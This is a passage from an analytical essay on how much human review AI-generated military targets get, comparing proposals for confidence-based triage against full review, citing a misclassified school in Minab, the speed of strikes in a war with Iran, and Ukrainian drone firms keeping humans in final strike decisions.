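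If 800 of 1,000 detections passed automatically, analysts could spend five times as long on each of the other 200. But the scheme depends on the accuracy of the confidence scores. If 98 per cent of the 800 are correct, analysts will not review 16 errors. If the weather or the enemy's camouflage has changed and only 90 per cent are correct, the number rises to 80.

Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes on unfamiliar images and recommend that analysts regularly inspect raw images without prompts from the AI. That would help analysts catch missed or misidentified vehicles, but a false record is harder to catch. The database entry for the school in Minab identified it as military, so a controller using that entry could have found high confidence and little risk to civilians, and recommended only a light check. A person would still make the final decision, but Lowrance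 and colleagues want to spread those decisions across several officers and levels of command to avoid delays. An officer deciding under those conditions would have little chance to investigate.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways take nearly the opposite position and want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage. With four stages and ten minutes for each, 1,000 targets would take about 670 hours, more than the 480 hours that 20 reviewers have in a day. A force with 20 reviewers would have to strike fewer targets, find more reviewers or take longer. Any of these would be acceptable for buildings that can wait, but the demand is unrealistic for launchers under fire.

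A better rule would still vary how much checking each target gets, as Lowrance and colleagues propose, but would base the amount on facts that the targeting software does not supply. Staff could give the longest reviews to sites near homes on a current map, to buildings without a recent photograph and to any target that will still be there tomorrow. They could review launchers in open country quickly. Nobody has published a test of such a rule, and staff would have to keep the map up to date.

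The war with Iran also raises doubts about how much speed achieves. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region nearly nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Iran's continued attacks weaken the assumption that more strikes per day will bring victory sooner, which is the main reason to hurry attacks on buildings. One war can't show that speed is useless, though, since Iran might have done more damage if the first strikes had been slower.

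Ukrainian drone companies work under more pressure than most because their users face an enemy who shoots back within minutes. According to Air Force Times, every company interviewed said it leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. But a drone operator usually sees the target on video while deciding, whereas an officer approving a list of buildings may see only their database entries.
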